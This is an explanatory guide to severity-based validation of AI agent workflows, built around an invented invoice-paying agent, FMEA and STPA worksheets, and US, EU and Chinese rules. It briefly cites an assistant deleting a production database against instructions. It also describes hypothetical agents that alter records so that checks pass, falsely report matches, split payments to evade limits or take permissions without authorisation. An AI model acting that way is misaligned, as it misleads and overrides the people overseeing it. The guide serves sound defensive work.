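# How to classify the failures of AI workflows by severity, and how to test, stop and audit them

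## What is being validated, and the terms needed

An AI workflow is a sequence of work steps in which an AI model produces outputs or takes actions that people or other systems rely on. Companies and public bodies use such workflows to sort claims, answer customers, summarise case files and pay bills. Before a workflow goes live, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough, usually based on the share of test cases that the model got right. That figure does not distinguish harmless errors from ruinous ones, because it counts a date in the wrong format the same as a payment to a fraudster.

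In validation by severity, analysts list the specific ways the workflow can fail, judge how much harm each would do, and put most of the testing, human review and emergency stops where the harm would be worst.

### What an average leaves out

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined how severe and how frequent the errors of AI agents are. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and chooses and carries out its own steps to complete a task. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of test tasks, repeating each task five times. One set simulated airline customer service. The agent had to refuse unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, check the customer's identity and resist attempts to talk it out of company policy. A language model read the full record of each of these runs to look for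 breaches. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach in every model. The newest models broke the rules much less often than the old ones, and severe breaches were rare in all models.

Those rates come from only 26 airline tasks, with a language model as judge, so they shouldn't be applied to other workflows. The pattern of many mild failures and a few grave ones is more useful. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) calls this pattern common among agents but gives no figures of its own.

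It is tempting to repair the average by giving worse errors more weight. Rabanser and colleagues do compute such a score. A mild breach counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a grave one 1.0, and the safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach) × (average weight of a breach).

An agent that commits a mild breach in 4% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and an agent that commits a grave breach in 1% scores 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99. The identical scores hide a difference that most managers would want to know about. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, because averaging it in would hide rare catastrophes. They treat any worsening in safety as a violation of a hard constraint.

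### An invented example: paying invoices

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to process its supplier invoices. The agent handles 20,000 invoices a month, averaging $2,500 each, or about $50 million in total. It reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price), edits the supplier's record and schedules the payment. That takes about four tool actions per invoice, or 80,000 a month. A tool action is one call by the agent to outside software, such as reading a file, editing a record or sending a payment.

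If the agent got 99% of invoices right, 200 a month would still be wrong, with a total face value of half a million dollars. Accuracy would be 99% whether all 200 had the wrong cost code, which a clerk would correct at the end of the month, or 199 did and the last one sent money to an account that a criminal supplied.

Validation here covers the whole system, of which the model is one part. Pan and colleagues count data, software, tools, memory and human oversight as parts of any deployed AI system. Two companies could run the same model on the same invoices and face quite different dangers if one has a clerk confirm every change of bank details and the other lets changes take effect immediately. Pan and colleagues also hold that a bare claim of reliability, such as "the agent is 99% accurate", means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence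 gathered under those conditions.

### What tool actions change

When a model only writes text, a person can usually catch an error before it does harm. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants, despite their mistakes, because someone reviews the code before it takes effect. They think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable running alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, also warns that because agents act autonomously, people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

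With tool actions, an error becomes an event in the world, as when an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against instructions. Some of these events are easy to reverse and some are not. For the invoice agent the steps differ a good deal:

| Step | What changes outside the model | If the step goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Nothing | There is nothing to undo, but every later step starts from the misread figure |
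| Match it to a purchase order | The order now shows as billed | A clerk can reopen the order |
| Edit the supplier's record | The bank details that later payments will use | A clerk can restore the old entry, once somebody notices |
| Schedule the payment | Money leaves on the due date | The company can cancel before that date; afterwards it depends on the recipient and the banks |

Payment is the more dangerous step for a single invoice, but over a few months an error in the supplier record may do more damage. A wrong payment costs one invoice, $2,500 on average, while a wrong account number in the record misdirects every payment to that supplier until somebody complains. Each of those payments will still match its invoice and purchase order.

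Errors can carry over from one step to the next. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and makes the wrong repair, though no component appears to have failed by itself. Testing each part separately could easily miss this kind of error.

Carry-over also distorts a common estimate of reliability, which multiplies the success rates of the individual actions. If each of the four tool actions went right 99% of the time, and errors occurred independently, then 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 96%, of invoices would be free of errors, and roughly 790 a month would contain at least one. But a misread supplier name causes errors in the match, the record and the payment together. At the same error rate per action, fewer than 790 invoices would then be faulty, and many of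 those would contain several errors. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying reliabilities in systems of several agents without evidence that the parts fail independently, and the warning seems just as apt for the steps of one agent.

A run can also reach the right result through wrong actions. For example, an agent might find that an invoice does not match its purchase order, alter the order to match, and then pay an amount that happens to be right. A test that checks only the payment will pass this run. For this reason, Pan and colleagues want testers to examine the entire sequence of actions. They also count it as reliable behavior when an agent stops and refers a doubtful case to a person.

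### Failure mode, cause and effect

Analysts distinguish a failure mode from its cause and its effect, though people use the word "failure" for all three. A failure mode is one specific way a step can go wrong, the cause is why it goes wrong, and the effect is what follows. For example, the invoice agent might write a wrong account number into a supplier's record (the failure mode) because a scan was smudged or an invoice was forged (the cause), and the company then pays a stranger (the effect).

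The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) distinguishes a failure's local effect on the item under study, its effect one level up, and its end effect on the whole system. For the wrong account number, the local effect would be a false entry, the effect one level up would be a misdirected payment, and the end effect would be a loss of money and a supplier who may stop delivering.

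The separation shows where a control can work. A control is anything that prevents a failure, catches it or limits its harm. Better scanning removes one cause but does not prevent forgery. A phone call to the supplier, on a number the company already had, catches the wrong account number whatever caused it. A cap on the first payment to any new account limits the effect if the other controls fail.

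The cause is often the hardest of the three to fill in for AI models. In the 1980 procedure, a cause is something like a physical or chemical process, a design defect or a misapplied part. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of advanced AI have no comparable account of their models, because the models' internal structure comes from an optimisation process run on data and nobody designed it beforehand. When a model misreads a clear scan, there may be no better explanation than that it sometimes does. Analysts can still describe the mode and follow its effects, and they have to rely on these for AI workflows.

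### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad the consequence of a failure is if it happens. Likelihood is how often people expect the failure in a stated amount of use, such as per 10,000 invoices. Risk is the combination of the two. Touzet and colleagues take this definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product safety standards. In finance, risk can refer to uncertain returns, and under ISO 31000, a standard for managing risk in organisations, the effect of a risk can be good. A team that validates an invoice workflow will probably include someone from finance, so it helps to agree on the meaning at the first meeting.

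The Department of Defense based severity on the worst consequence that could ultimately follow from a failure, rather than the actual one. A wrong account number would therefore be equally severe whether a clerk spots it within the hour or nobody spots it for months. The clerk's early catch counts toward detection, which is the chance that a person or program catches a failure before it does harm. A near miss is an event that did no harm but could readily have done so.

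A few more terms describe what the organisation does with its list of failures. A validation check is a test, with a pass mark set in advance, that a workflow must pass before or during use. For instance, the company might give the agent test invoices with altered bank details and require it to refer every one to a clerk. A stop rule is a condition, also set in advance, under which the organisation halts or restricts the workflow. For example, the company might suspend all payments to recently edited accounts as soon as one supplier reports not receiving a payment that the bank shows as sent.

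A trace is the recorded sequence of a run's inputs, model outputs and tool actions. An audit trail is a set of protected records from which an outsider can establish what happened, which person or system did it, on whose authority and using what information. A trace that the agent could edit is not an audit trail, however detailed it is.

### Where the practice comes from

Most of this vocabulary is military. The US armed forces published a procedure for analysing failure modes and their effects in 1949, and NASA issued its own for the Apollo programme in 1966. The method, now known as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), lists step by step how each part can fail, why, and with what result. Civil aviation, car making and health care later adopted it. A companion standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), covers how to find and reduce hazards in general. Its first edition,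 from July 1969, had 22 pages according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882*, and the current one, from September 2023, has 106 according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1*. Makers of medical devices have their own international standard, ISO 14971, which also combines the probability of harm with its severity.

Banks came to validation differently, through their reliance on statistical models, for example to score borrowers. In April 2011 two US regulators issued joint guidance on managing the risk that such models are wrong or that staff misuse them, and validation was a central part of that guidance.

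None of these traditions fits AI agents without changes. The 1980 military procedure states in its scope that "This standard does not apply to software", although the system safety standard does cover software. The bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes the old letter, SR 11-7. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks. A bank whose agent pays invoices therefore has no model guidance written for that agent. The regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. More broadly, developers and users of agents generally lack standardised safety practices, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus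 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it remains unclear whether earlier research on the reliability of software agents applies to agents built on language models. Pan and colleagues are more confident, arguing that failure analysis, testing, monitoring and corrective action still work as a single programme if engineers reinterpret the terms. Exposure might mean tool calls instead of miles driven, and a repair might mean retraining a model or narrowing its permissions. Touzet and colleagues report that people working in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the rest. An opaque model cannot provide a firm guarantee, but ordinary software around it sometimes can, for instance by refusing any payment to an account that no clerk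 has confirmed.

### The order of the work

The tasks are done in order because each needs the result of the one before. The organisation first sets the scope by specifying the workflow, its tools and permissions, and its intended use. It then identifies possible failures, rates the severity of each, and ranks them by severity and likelihood. Starting with the highest-ranked failures, it designs the tests and sets their pass marks and the stop rules. Next, it proves auditability by checking that an outsider can reconstruct a run from the records. Once the workflow is live, the organisation adds unforeseen errors and near misses to the list of failures.

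The eight steps of the Department of Defense's system safety process are broadly similar, from documenting the approach to managing risk over the system's life. In one step, which companies tend to leave implicit, a designated authority formally accepts the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to a known hazard. The department also expects users to repeat steps. This will happen often with AI workflows because, according to Pan and colleagues, a change of prompt, policy, model or tool can invalidate earlier evidence, and the organisation must then retest whatever the change affects.

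## Setting the scope and the level of rigour

Before listing failures, the organisation has to decide which parts of the workflow to analyse and how much evidence each part needs. If the scope is too narrow, the team will miss failures that begin outside it, such as a forged invoice that arrives by email. If every part gets the strictest treatment, the team will spend most of its time on minor details such as cost codes.

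### Drawing the workflow map

A workflow map starts at the event that triggers the agent and ends at the last effect outside the company. For the invoice agent, it runs from the arrival of an email to the arrival of money in a bank account. The map shows each step, the data that passes to the next step, the software systems involved, and the points where a person can intervene.

The four steps described so far (read, match, edit, schedule) leave out several things that belong on the map. Invoices arrive in a mailbox that anyone can write to. Purchase orders come from a purchasing system that other staff also edit. A clerk receives the doubtful cases, and a bank carries out the payments. The company may decide not to test the bank's software, but it should write down that decision and the reason.

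It is safer to draw the map from the agent's permissions than from its instructions. A prompt might tell the agent to change only addresses and account numbers, while its login also allows it to delete suppliers. Deletion then belongs on the map, because only the prompt prevents it. US bank examiners may ask about similar things. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of a framework discussed below, lists what a bank may document before deployment, including what the agent is and is not designed to do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may reach, and which actions it could take.

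### Five facts about every tool

Next, the team lists every tool and records five facts about each. Here is the list for the invoice workflow, with invented entries:

| Tool action | Reads or writes | Reversible? | Largest possible effect of one call | Whose credentials | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Reads | Nothing to undo, but nobody can recall leaked data | Exposes one supplier's prices and bank details | The agent's own read-only account | Accounts payable manager |
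| Match it to a purchase order | Writes | Yes, a clerk can reopen the order | Clears a false invoice for payment, up to the value of the largest open order | The agent's own account in the purchasing system | Purchasing manager |
| Edit the supplier's record | Writes | The record yes, the payments made meanwhile perhaps not | Redirects every payment to that supplier until somebody notices | A clerk's login | Supplier records manager |
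| Schedule the payment | Writes | Yes until the due date, then it depends on the recipient and the banks | Sends one payment as large as the payment software allows | The company's payment account | Treasurer |

The fourth column covers the worst call the software would accept, so the average invoice of $2,500 doesn't affect it. If the payment software has no upper limit, the entry in the last row is the whole account balance. A company that can't fill in this cell is probably missing a control.

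The credentials column shows that the agent edits supplier records with a clerk's login, so the system will record every change as the clerk's work. After a fraud, nobody could tell from that record whether the clerk or the agent changed the account number. The agent needs its own login, with no more rights than the task requires.

The row for supplier records is also too broad. Correcting a postal address and replacing a bank account number use the same tool, but only the second can divert money. The team should split the row, and ideally the tool as well, so that the company can give the agent one permission without the other.

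Each entry in the last column should name one person who has agreed to be listed there. A department is too vague, and the model's vendor doesn't know how the company uses the model.

### The FDA's two classes of process risk

How strict the testing must be depends partly on the law and partly on the company's own choice. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out a detailed method for software that medical device makers use in their factories and quality systems, including AI tools. It dates from 3 February 2026 and replaces a final version of September 2025. The guidance is not binding, but the law requires device makers to validate such software.

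The FDA classes a software function as high process risk when its failure "may result in a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety", and every other function as "not high". The FDA acknowledges that risk lies on a spectrum, and a manufacturer may call a function "moderate" or "intermediate" for its own purposes, but the recommendations for "not high" functions still apply to it.

The FDA expects manufacturers to consider all reasonably foreseeable failures, including unlikely ones. A power cut may be unlikely in any given month, but a manufacturer should expect one over the life of a factory. A team therefore cannot move a dangerous function out of the high-risk class by arguing that it rarely fails.

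The guidance gives two examples of software that reorders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, that person should catch any mix-up and reject them, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. If the software also does the checking, a mix-up could reach a patient, so the risk is high.

In the US military procedure, by contrast, the chance that a person will catch an error does not lower its severity. The FDA gives credit for such a check because it is grading how much assurance the software needs. That is reasonable if the check works. A clerk's review should lower the class of the edit tool if the clerk confirms bank details by telephone, but not if the clerk clicks "approve" on hundreds of changes a day.

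For software functions with high process risk, the FDA suggests scripted testing, in which testers follow written cases, or a mix of scripted and unscripted testing. For other functions, it suggests unscripted testing, in which testers may run realistic scenarios, use past failures to guess where errors might be, or explore the software freely. Manufacturers can use another method when it suits the function better.

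| | Scripted testing, in its robust form | Unscripted testing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Objectives, step-by-step cases and expected results, with independent review when appropriate | None, except that exploratory testing has broad objectives with pass and fail criteria |
| Results | An outcome for every case, and details of any failure | Details of any failure |
| Report | Detailed | A summary of what the testers tried |

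Whatever the method, the record should include the intended use, the result of the risk analysis, the problems found, a conclusion on whether the software is acceptable, and who tested it and when. The record can be short, and in the FDA's example it takes less than a page. A manufacturer tests a spreadsheet that graphs data on defective products. The tester accidentally types text into a number field and gets an error. The manufacturer restricts the field to numbers, repeats the test and signs off the spreadsheet.

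The FDA generally doesn't require validation of accounting software, so the invoice agent probably wouldn't need it even at a device maker. The company can still use the method if it replaces "compromises safety" with a harm of its own, such as money going to the wrong party. Passing a scripted test is much weaker evidence for an AI model than for ordinary software, which usually gives the same result each time it runs the same case, because the model may pass a case on one run and fail it on the next.

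### Materiality in US banking

SR 26-2, the April 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, ties the strictness of oversight to a model's materiality, which depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, and a bank might measure it by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is what the model is for. A model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk is generally more material than one that does neither.

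For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and check whether its use grows. A material model needs more rigorous oversight. All model risk management should involve what the agencies call effective challenge, meaning critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force changes. The agencies consider materiality together with a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. They warn that even an accurate model can carry high risk if staff use it for the wrong purpose.

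Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a business need is urgent, a bank may use the model before validating it, provided it tells the people concerned about the model's limits and considers restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors do not criticise a bank solely for failing to comply with the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

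The guidance excludes agentic AI, so none of this applies directly to the invoice agent. The agencies expect a bank's existing risk management to determine the controls for such tools. As of 9 July 2026, they had planned but not yet issued a request for information on banks' use of AI, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a note from the consulting firm CRA.

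Examiners did not wait for it and had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). On 4 November the OCC, which supervises national banks, announced a framework for its own examiners (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general.

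The framework, OCC (2026), mainly concerns the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. A bank may grade a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster, the relevant factors also include reversibility, the scope of permissions and dependence on other systems. Much of the tool inventory above would help a bank answer an examiner who asked about these factors.

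Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Many banks will presumably do so anyway, since the framework shows what an examiner may ask. For now, banks have their own risk management, some principles they can borrow from SR 26-2, and documents written for examiners.

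### The EU and China

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 grades systems by what people use them for and has two high-risk classes. The first covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, or is itself such a product, where EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second covers a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, education, border control and assessing creditworthiness. Paying suppliers is not on the list, but if the company used the same model to screen job applicants, that system would probably be high-risk.

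Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the life of a high-risk system. The provider, usually the developer, must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and evaluate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must update this evaluation with what it learns after the system goes on sale, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. High-risk systems also carry logging and incident-reporting duties. Article 9 does not cover a company's own financial losses, so a compliant provider might never have assessed the risk of misdirected payments.

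The 2024 text of the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A company should therefore take its dates from the current consolidated text.

China's main framework is voluntary. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, calls for grading risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, then matching safeguards to the grade. Version 2.0 used the same three dimensions and had five levels, starting at low risk, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Regulators can still use version 3.0 as a yardstick, according to a legal scholar interviewed on Chinese state television and quoted in 陈 (2026),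 *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*. A separate Chinese draft standard also takes account of the task, distinguishing content generation from decision support and autonomous control, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*.

The invoice agent's scenario is business payments, and its scale is 20,000 invoices a month. Scale matters because one flaw can repeat across thousands of invoices before anybody sees a pattern. Level of intelligence is harder to determine, and the Chinese approach to it conflicts with that of the OCC, which plays down sophistication.

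The OCC has the better argument about permissions, since even a crude script with access to the bank can empty an account. But a more capable agent may also find ways around its restrictions. TC260 lists this as a risk of current models, which may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation in order to finish a task. A company can account for both positions by grading the agent by what it can do with its tools, then relying less on written instructions and more on technical limits the more capable the agent is.

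### One grade for the workflow, or one for each action

Materiality, the EU classes and China's three dimensions all grade a whole model, system or use. The FDA recommends looking at individual features and functions, and illustrates why in its guidance with another spreadsheet. The vendor's own testing may be enough if a manufacturer only types temperature readings into the spreadsheet, but the manufacturer may have to validate any formulas it adds to monitor the production process.

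Giving the whole invoice workflow a single grade causes problems whether the grade is high or low. If it is "high" and a person must approve every tool action, the company needs 80,000 approvals a month. At a minute each, that is about 1,333 hours, or the work of roughly eight full-time clerks. A quarter of that time would be spent confirming that the agent may read an invoice. If the grade is "low", the company checks a new bank account number no more carefully than a postcode.

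Some vendors nevertheless recommend grading the whole system. The *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) sorts agents into four scopes by their level of agency and human oversight, beginning with read-only systems that follow fixed paths. The blogger kenhuangus, in a post also titled *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, objects that such a scheme has no obvious place for an agent with broad read access and narrow write access. The invoice agent with a split edit tool might well be such an agent.

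Categories that are too broad can be dangerous. In the early 2000s, investors and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as equally safe, from company bonds to complex securities built on mortgages. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) cites this as an example of how a small classification error can persist and grow until it threatens the whole system.

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) sets autonomy for each kind of action. Its table gives each workflow one row, which records five decisions. The guide is for heads of computer security, but Zeltser says the same table could be used for an agent that pays invoices. Many organisations have nothing like it. In a 2026 survey that Zeltser cites, 39% of respondents described their use of generative AI for security work as informal, with no policy.

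Zeltser distinguishes five kinds of action (read, write, send, spend and delete) and five levels of autonomy, which the security training organisation SANS summarises. At the Manual level, a person does everything. At Advisory, the AI recommends and a person acts. At Supervised, the AI acts only after a person approves each action. At Conditional, it acts alone within set limits and a person handles the exceptions. At Independent, it acts alone and a person audits its actions afterwards. The largest step is from Supervised to Conditional, where a person stops approving each action.

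The organisation chooses a level by comparing how far a mistake could spread with how quickly somebody could undo it. In Zeltser's example, an agent that removes fraudulent emails from staff mailboxes needs a person's approval to delete them permanently. It can handle routine removals alone if it moves the messages to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them. The invoice company could similarly set every due date at least a few days after scheduling, so that a clerk has time to cancel.

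A completed row for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Reading: Independent. Matching: Conditional, if supplier and amount agree with the order. Changing bank details: Supervised. Scheduling payments: Conditional, up to a fixed limit |
| Accountable person | Finance director |
| Gate (where a person approves or reverses an action) | A clerk telephones the supplier before new bank details take effect |
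| Residual risk | A fraudster also controls the supplier's telephone; a cap on the first payment limits the loss |
| What reopens the decision | A payment to a wrong account, a new model version, or the row's expiry date |

Grading by action can miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions that each look acceptable. An agent that reaches a payment limit might split one large invoice into several payments, each below the limit. A false match itself changes only the status of an order, which a clerk can reopen, but it allows a payment that may be impossible to recover. Similarly, the Federal Reserve asks banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because models can depend on each other and share the same data.

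The company can address much of this with two changes. It can grade each action by the worst later action it makes possible, so that matching would be graded closer to payment than to reading. It can also limit totals, such as the amount paid to one supplier in a day, in addition to limiting single calls.

The invoice company needs both kinds of grade. The grade of the whole workflow determines which laws apply and how senior its approver must be. The grades of the actions determine where to put scripted tests and human approval. A simpler workflow can do with just the overall grade. The FDA accepts that grading a piece of software's functions separately may not help if they all serve one purpose, and the same is probably true of an agent whose only tool is a read-only search.

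## Deriving failure modes from the design of the workflow

The workflow map and the tool list show what the agent can do. The team now has to work out how each action could go wrong. Teams usually start with an FMEA worksheet, which has a row for each failure mode.

### Filling in the worksheet

The team should include people who do the work as well as people who built the software. For the invoice agent, that might mean a clerk, a buyer, someone from treasury and the engineer who set up the agent. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) advises hospitals to plan 10 to 15 hours of meetings, spread over four to six sessions, for a first FMEA on a narrow topic.

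Each row begins with the step's function, which is what the step has to achieve. For example, the function might be "Keep the supplier's bank details correct, and change them only at the supplier's request". This wording makes it easier to see how the agent could fail than "Edit the supplier's record", which only names an activity. The agent might ignore a genuine request, change the wrong supplier's record, or make a change the supplier never asked for. Each of these is a separate failure mode and gets its own row.

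The team then writes down the likely cause, the effect on the step itself and the final effect on the company. It describes the final effect as if nobody caught the failure. It also lists the existing controls (planned ones don't count), the action it wants taken, and the person responsible for that action.

Whether something is a cause or a failure mode depends on the level of the analysis. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a car industry example about the motor that raises a window. When the part holding the carbon brushes bends, the motor's switching system connects the wrong coils and the motor turns too weakly. The wrong connection is a failure mode in an analysis of the switching system, but a cause in an analysis of the whole motor. Likewise, a misread amount is a failure mode of reading an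 invoice and a cause of a wrong payment. The invoice team should pick one level, such as the single tool action, and stay with it so that the same failure doesn't appear in several rows under different names.

Here are four rows from the invented invoice workflow, shown as columns to fit the page. From here on, F1 to F4 refer to these failure modes.

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Edit the supplier's record | Schedule the payment | Read the invoice | Match it to a purchase order |
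| Function | Keep bank details correct, and change them only at the supplier's request | Pay each approved invoice once | Record the amount the supplier billed | Confirm that the company ordered the goods at that price |
| Failure mode | The agent changes a supplier's bank details on the strength of a forged message | The agent pays an invoice twice, because a tool times out and the agent retries | The agent reads a wrong amount from a scan | The agent reports a match to a purchase order that it never made |
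| Cause | Anyone can write to the mailbox, and the forgery looks genuine | The first payment went through, but the confirmation never arrived | A poor scan or an unusual layout | Often unknown |
| Local effect | A false account number in the record | Two scheduled payments for one invoice | A false amount, which later steps use | The invoice counts as matched, though the order is untouched |
| Final effect | Payments to that supplier go to a criminal until somebody notices | The company is out of pocket unless the supplier returns the money | The company pays too much or too little | The company pays for goods it never ordered |
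| Existing control | A clerk telephones the supplier | A clerk can cancel before the due date | The match compares the amount with the order | None |
| Action | Have the software block the new account until the clerk has recorded the call | Have the payment software refuse a second payment for the same invoice | Send a clerk any invoice whose lines do not add up to its total | Have the payment software look up the match in the purchasing system |
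| Owner | Supplier records manager | Treasurer | Accounts payable manager | Purchasing manager |

F1's name includes part of its cause. Strictly, the failure mode is a false account number in the record, but the team treats forged messages and smudged scans separately because they need different controls.

F2 can happen without any mistake by the model. The agent sends a payment instruction and the payment software accepts it, but the reply gets lost or arrives after the time limit. The agent sees an error and sends the instruction again, and the software treats it as a new payment. To prevent this, the company can attach the same unique reference to every attempt to pay an invoice, so that the software recognises the repeat.

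Designs prone to this failure seem to be common. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows built on n8n, an automation platform, and found that people relied more often on local settings, such as "retry" or "continue on failure", than on a separate process for recovering from errors. The study used the workflow files, so it shows how people configured their workflows but not how often double payments or similar accidents occurred.

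F4's row has the fewest entries. No existing control would catch this failure, because the payment step relies on the agent's own report. The fix is to ignore that report and check the system of record (the authoritative source for a given fact), which for matches is the purchasing system.

The action row can often hold more than one entry. AWS's *Implementation guidelines for FMEA* distinguish actions that prevent a failure, detect it, limit its scope or speed up recovery. For F2, the unique reference is a preventive action. A daily search for equal payments to the same supplier would help detect the failure, a cap on the supplier's daily total would limit its scope, and a standing agreement with suppliers to return overpayments would help with recovery.

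Pan and colleagues add a column for signals that a failure may be under way. For faulty tools, they list spikes in tool errors and runs that take more steps than usual. The treasurer could therefore treat a rise in timeouts from the payment software as a possible sign of F2, before any double payment shows up on a bank statement.

### What the worksheet leaves out

Harm can occur even when every part works, whereas an FMEA team looks for parts that fail. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a day when rental cars brought Washington state's ferry system to a standstill, although the ferries and the cars' anti-theft devices worked as designed. A rental company had fitted its cars with devices that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. The ferries moved the cars with their engines off, so nobody could drive them ashore on arrival.

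Something similar could happen with invoices. A supplier notices an error in its invoice and sends a corrected one under a new number. The agent reads both invoices correctly and matches them to the same large order, which has enough money left to cover them. The payment software looks for repeated invoice numbers and finds none, so the company pays twice. None of the four rows above describes how this happens.

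Failures can also combine. The worksheet lists the match as the existing control for F3, and it is a decent one because a misread amount will usually disagree with the order. F4, in which the agent never made the match, does damage on its own only if the invoice is false or wrong. But if both occur on one invoice, as could well happen when a scan is hard to read, the wrong amount goes straight through to payment.

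A team could add rows for combinations, but their number grows quickly. Four failure modes form 6 pairs, and 50 form 1,225. Younus and colleagues also report two weaknesses of FMEA, both of which apply to agents. It tends to overlook risks at the boundaries between subsystems, and it becomes speculative for technology with no history of failures.

### STPA and its four kinds of unsafe control action

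Researchers at MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents like the one on the ferries. Analysts look for instructions that would be dangerous in some circumstances, rather than for broken parts.

The analysis has four steps. The team first lists the losses it wants to avoid, such as money going to the wrong party, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will end in a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For the invoice workflow there might be two:

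- H1: the payment software holds a payment that the company does not owe, or one addressed to the wrong account.
- H2: an approved invoice is about to fall due and has no scheduled payment.

The team then draws the control structure, which shows the instructions each person or system gives to another (control actions) and the information that comes back (feedback). The finance director sets limits for the agent, the agent sends instructions to the payment software, and the software returns confirmations. A clerk can cancel payments.

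In the third step, the team takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Here they are for "schedule payment":

| How the control action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing it | The agent schedules nothing for an approved invoice that is about to fall due | H2 |
| Providing it | The agent schedules a payment for an invoice that already has one (F2), or when the purchasing system shows no match (F4) | H1 |
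| Providing it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent schedules a payment to a new account before the clerk has telephoned the supplier | H1 |
| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | Monthly payments for a rented machine continue after the company has returned it | H1 |

Leveson and Thomas apply the last kind only to continuous actions, such as braking. It can't apply to a single payment, so the example uses a recurring one.

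An entry should name the controller, the kind of unsafe action, the action itself, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because engineers would not have included an action that was always unsafe. Scheduling a payment is harmless in itself, but "the agent schedules a payment when the purchasing system shows no match" leads to H1. This entry can be rewritten as a requirement that software can enforce: the agent must not schedule a payment unless the purchasing system shows a match.

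None of F1 to F4 matches the example of the agent scheduling nothing. A careful FMEA team might have thought of it, but STPA requires the team to consider the omission of every action.

In the last step, the team looks for scenarios that would cause each unsafe action. In an account published by USENIX in December 2024, Google engineers group these scenarios into four types. The controller may behave wrongly, it may get wrong or missing feedback, its instruction may never arrive, or the system that receives the instruction may behave wrongly. F2 is a case of missing feedback. The agent gets no confirmation, so it assumes the payment failed and reasonably retries.

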